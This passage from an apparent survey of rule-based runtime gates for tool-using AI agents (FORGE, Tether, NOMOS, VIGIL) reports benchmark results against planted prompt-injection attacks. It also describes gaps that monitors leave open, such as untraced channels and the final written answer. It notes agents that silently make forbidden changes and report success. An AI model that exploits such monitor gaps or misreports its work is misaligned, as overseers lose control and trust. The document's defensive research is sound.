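Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on untrusted input. `HasSecret` spreads the same way from confidential files. An agent may therefore email a summary of a supplier's document to someone outside the company. It may not send the email if a confidential file also influenced it, even if another agent read that file and passed on the contents.

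Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no denied action runs, provided that FORGE, like Schneider's monitors, intercepts every relevant action in time and receives correct facts. An unnecessary edge in the graph can only make FORGE stricter, but a missing edge can let a violation go undetected.

### What Tether's proof covers

A coding agent's tool call may reveal little about its effects, since a command like "run this script" could do almost anything. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and infers simpler actions from them, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

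In the paper's example, a company's inventory is labeled "sensitive" and a status report is labeled "public". The agent uploads the report, which the policy allows. It then copies the inventory into the report, and Tether changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats the exact upload command, Tether blocks it. Tether labels files conservatively. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, whether or not it did.

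Policy authors write Tether's rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used it to prove four general properties:

- One rule's denial overrides other rules' permissions, and adding rules cannot undo it.
- No action can bypass a policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order in which the rules appear does not affect the decision.
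- A denied action leaves the security labels as they were.

A policy's author can also prove that the policy has a desired property, for example that the agent gets no network access after reading a sensitive file.

The proofs cover only the simplified actions and their labels. They do not establish that Tether correctly infers those actions from what a command did. Sistla and colleagues tested that step with automatically generated inputs instead. If Tether missed a copy, the proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a sequence of actions that did not happen. The operating system, tracing software, temporary file system, network filter and Lean itself also have to work correctly, and someone first has to label the inventory as sensitive.

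### Violations stopped and work lost

NOMOS and FORGE have both been tested on τ²-bench and on AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions planted in documents and messages to divert the agent from its user's request. The table compares agents with and without each gate. For AgentDojo, the last column covers runs without an attack.

| System and task | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
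| --- | --- | --- |
| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of database changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of database changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 0% of attacks | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo Slack | 70.5% → 0% of attacks | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| FORGE, all of AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, drug-safety research | 40 → 0 unauthorised queries | 15 of 15 in both |

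Both gates stopped most violations, but the amount of legitimate work they blocked varied widely. In Slack, an office messaging service, NOMOS stopped every attack but also almost all the useful work. Its rules there allow the agent to write only to channels and people that the user named. Ordinary Slack tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent found by reading messages, so the rule blocks them along with planted instructions. The rule blocks much less legitimate work in banking, where users usually name the recipient or have paid them before.

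FORGE's AgentDojo figures are for OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that bans consequential tool calls once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. It let through 0.6% of attacks, slightly fewer than the less strict policy, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks. In the drug-safety study, each agent instance needed a supervisor's approval to query a government database, and approval from an earlier session did not count.

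The NOMOS results warrant caution. Yu and colleagues work for a company that has not released the system's code. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own, and for some tasks they chose the wording with the attacks in mind. The airline and retail results don't have this problem because those policies came with their benchmark. However, the airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353, though it completed more tasks.

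They also reran Progent on the banking tasks, using the version in which a language model writes rules for each user request. It reduced the attack success rate to 5.6% and the task completion rate to 62.5%. They say Progent's developers report better results for this version, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and task completion falling by about 3 points. Those results are for a different agent model and the whole benchmark. For AgentSpec, they quote only a figure about machine-written rules, discussed below.

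VIGIL's and Tether's developers report detection rates instead. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, where it found 95.8% of the violations and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. They then examined 216 runs of published "skills" (packages of instructions and tools for agents) and confirmed violations in 34. One was due to a defect in the specification of NVIDIA's skills, and the maintainer acknowledged the defect.

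Sistla and colleagues ran Tether on two collections of programming tasks, with 344 adversarial and 1,590 benign runs. Tether blocked every attack they counted as in scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of benign runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The perfect score depends on that scope, which excludes attacks that work through systems Tether cannot trace and attacks that involve no forbidden flow of data.

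Checking a call against rules takes very little time. NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per decision, and FORGE usually takes less than a millisecond. When Yu and colleagues replaced their rule-based gate with a second language model that checked each change, runs took 74% longer. A rule-based gate adds more time when it blocks a call, because the model has to read the error and try again. In a small test of FORGE's data-flow rules, the average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

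These checks do not make the model itself more likely to follow the rules. In the banking tests with the gate on, Gemma still attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 attacked runs, and the gate blocked it every time. In eight runs, an attack prompted the agent to make a payment that the rules permitted.

### When blocking a call helps the agent succeed

The airline agents completed more tasks with a gate than without one. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied why in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. The database is then wrong, but no error appears and the agent may report success. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the failures they observed were silent in this way.

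Four hand-written checks block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not read. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. After a block, the agent could still find an acceptable solution, whereas once it had wrongly cancelled a booking, the task had already failed.

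The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check blocked something at least once, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check, whose 161 blocks were all correct. Another check had a precision of only 5%, meaning about 19 of every 20 blocks were mistaken. This wasn't visible in the overall gain, and Reddy and colleagues found it only when they examined each check separately.

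The checks added little in the retail shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. This fits the NOMOS results, even though Yu and colleagues found many violations in the shop. Most of the calls their gate blocked there lacked a confirmation, and a change made without one can still leave the database exactly as the benchmark expects. Blocking such a change enforces the policy without raising the agent's score.

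Stronger models may have less to gain. Reddy and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 improve from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar gain for the same model on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

### Errors in turning a policy into rules

A gate enforces whatever rules it has, so mistakes in translation matter more here than in advice that a model may ignore. The language model in NOMOS proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Software found that 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the shop rules could not work as written. It repaired or rejected these, merged duplicates and dropped candidates that appeared in too few of five attempts, leaving 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop.

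One faulty candidate rule came from the requirement to establish a customer's identity at the start of the conversation. It blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any of them. Other candidates required the customer's approval to check a flight's status, or referred to information that the tool never receives. In a separate trial without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

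The software finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It cannot detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In a test with a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old runs, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

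A subtler fault remained in an airline rule, which turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a block on all changes to such bookings, although another clause lets passengers upgrade the cabin while keeping their flights. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same mistake, so the two sets agreed. As with the faulty versions of Amazons, agreement between encodings was poor evidence that either was right. A language model acting as a judge disputed the resulting refusals, but it was unreliable, since 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules in an earlier audit were clear factual errors.

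Rule encodings can also omit clauses of the policy. The NOMOS compiler produced candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. More than half of the retail violations that got past the gate broke two clauses for which it had no rule, one of them about where refunds may go. Yu and colleagues quote figures from AgentSpec's developers that suggest the same tendency. Rules that a language model wrote for embodied agents had a precision of about 96% but a recall of about 71%, so omissions were more common than inventions.

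Some policies also require actions, which makes the translation harder. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a checker for a voice assistant in a car. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are open by 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the checker works out that the first two must close and sends those two calls to the model to add to its plan. If the compiler can't express a rule in this form, the rule becomes only a suggestion.

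The assistant completed 53.3% of 30 test tasks in all three attempts, compared with 50.0% for the benchmark organisers' own agent, a difference of one task. The gap was larger for tasks completed at least once, at 80.0% compared with 66.7%. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, largely because language models draft, review and revise each answer, and such a delay would be hard to accept while driving. Bouchekir and colleagues add that their checks don't apply where no compiled rule covers the task.

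### Rules about events that nobody recorded

Even a correct rule works only when it is applied to the right facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agents. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting, disabling protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device.

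The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. In the banking tasks, where nearly every run includes a payment, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of risky words would have given the same results.

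On a second benchmark of multi-step attacks, the rules flagged 347 of 483. Three other monitoring programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347. This agreement makes a fault in the monitors unlikely, but it doesn't supply information missing from the logs. Translating tool names into the terms of the rules also caused errors. At first, the software treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, even in "Slack".

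Rules worked better when the logs recorded more, such as the source of a payee's details. Such records are useful only if an attacker can't write to them, so Kekatos and colleagues tied each detail to the lookup that had produced it. They propose twelve fields that every log should contain. They measured alarms in old logs and didn't test how an agent would respond to being blocked, so the 29.3% is a high-end indication of how much work might be lost, not a measurement.

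### How this differs from a board game

A GDL program can list every legal move, but nobody can list every permitted email or script. A gate can therefore only check the calls that the model proposes, and cannot act as a mask that gives the model a complete set of permitted actions. Some of what an agent does also involves no call. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded blocked calls, most of the attacks that still succeeded against FORGE's rules worked through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check.

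A tool call can change things that the monitor has no record of, whereas in a game the `next` rules determine everything that a move changes. VIGIL's log does not show what happens inside a script, and FORGE covers only the channels that somebody has connected to it. Tether traces scripts, but it can't follow data in detail through a database or a program that was already running in the background. It can block access to these altogether, but that also prevents any legitimate work that needs them.

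The words in a policy are often harder to define precisely than the rules of a game. Code can read from the game state whether a cell is blank, but no database field records whether a change is "authorised". NOMOS uses the customer's "yes" as a substitute, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes that the agent announced together. The unguarded airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" is enough for all of them. Bouchekir and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the in-car assistant, because code could check whether it had asked the driver a question but not whether it should have.

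"Harmful" is harder still to check, because two deletions can look the same even if only one removes a file someone needed. A company can instead require an employee to approve each deletion. The gate then checks that the approval exists, and the employee has to judge the harm.
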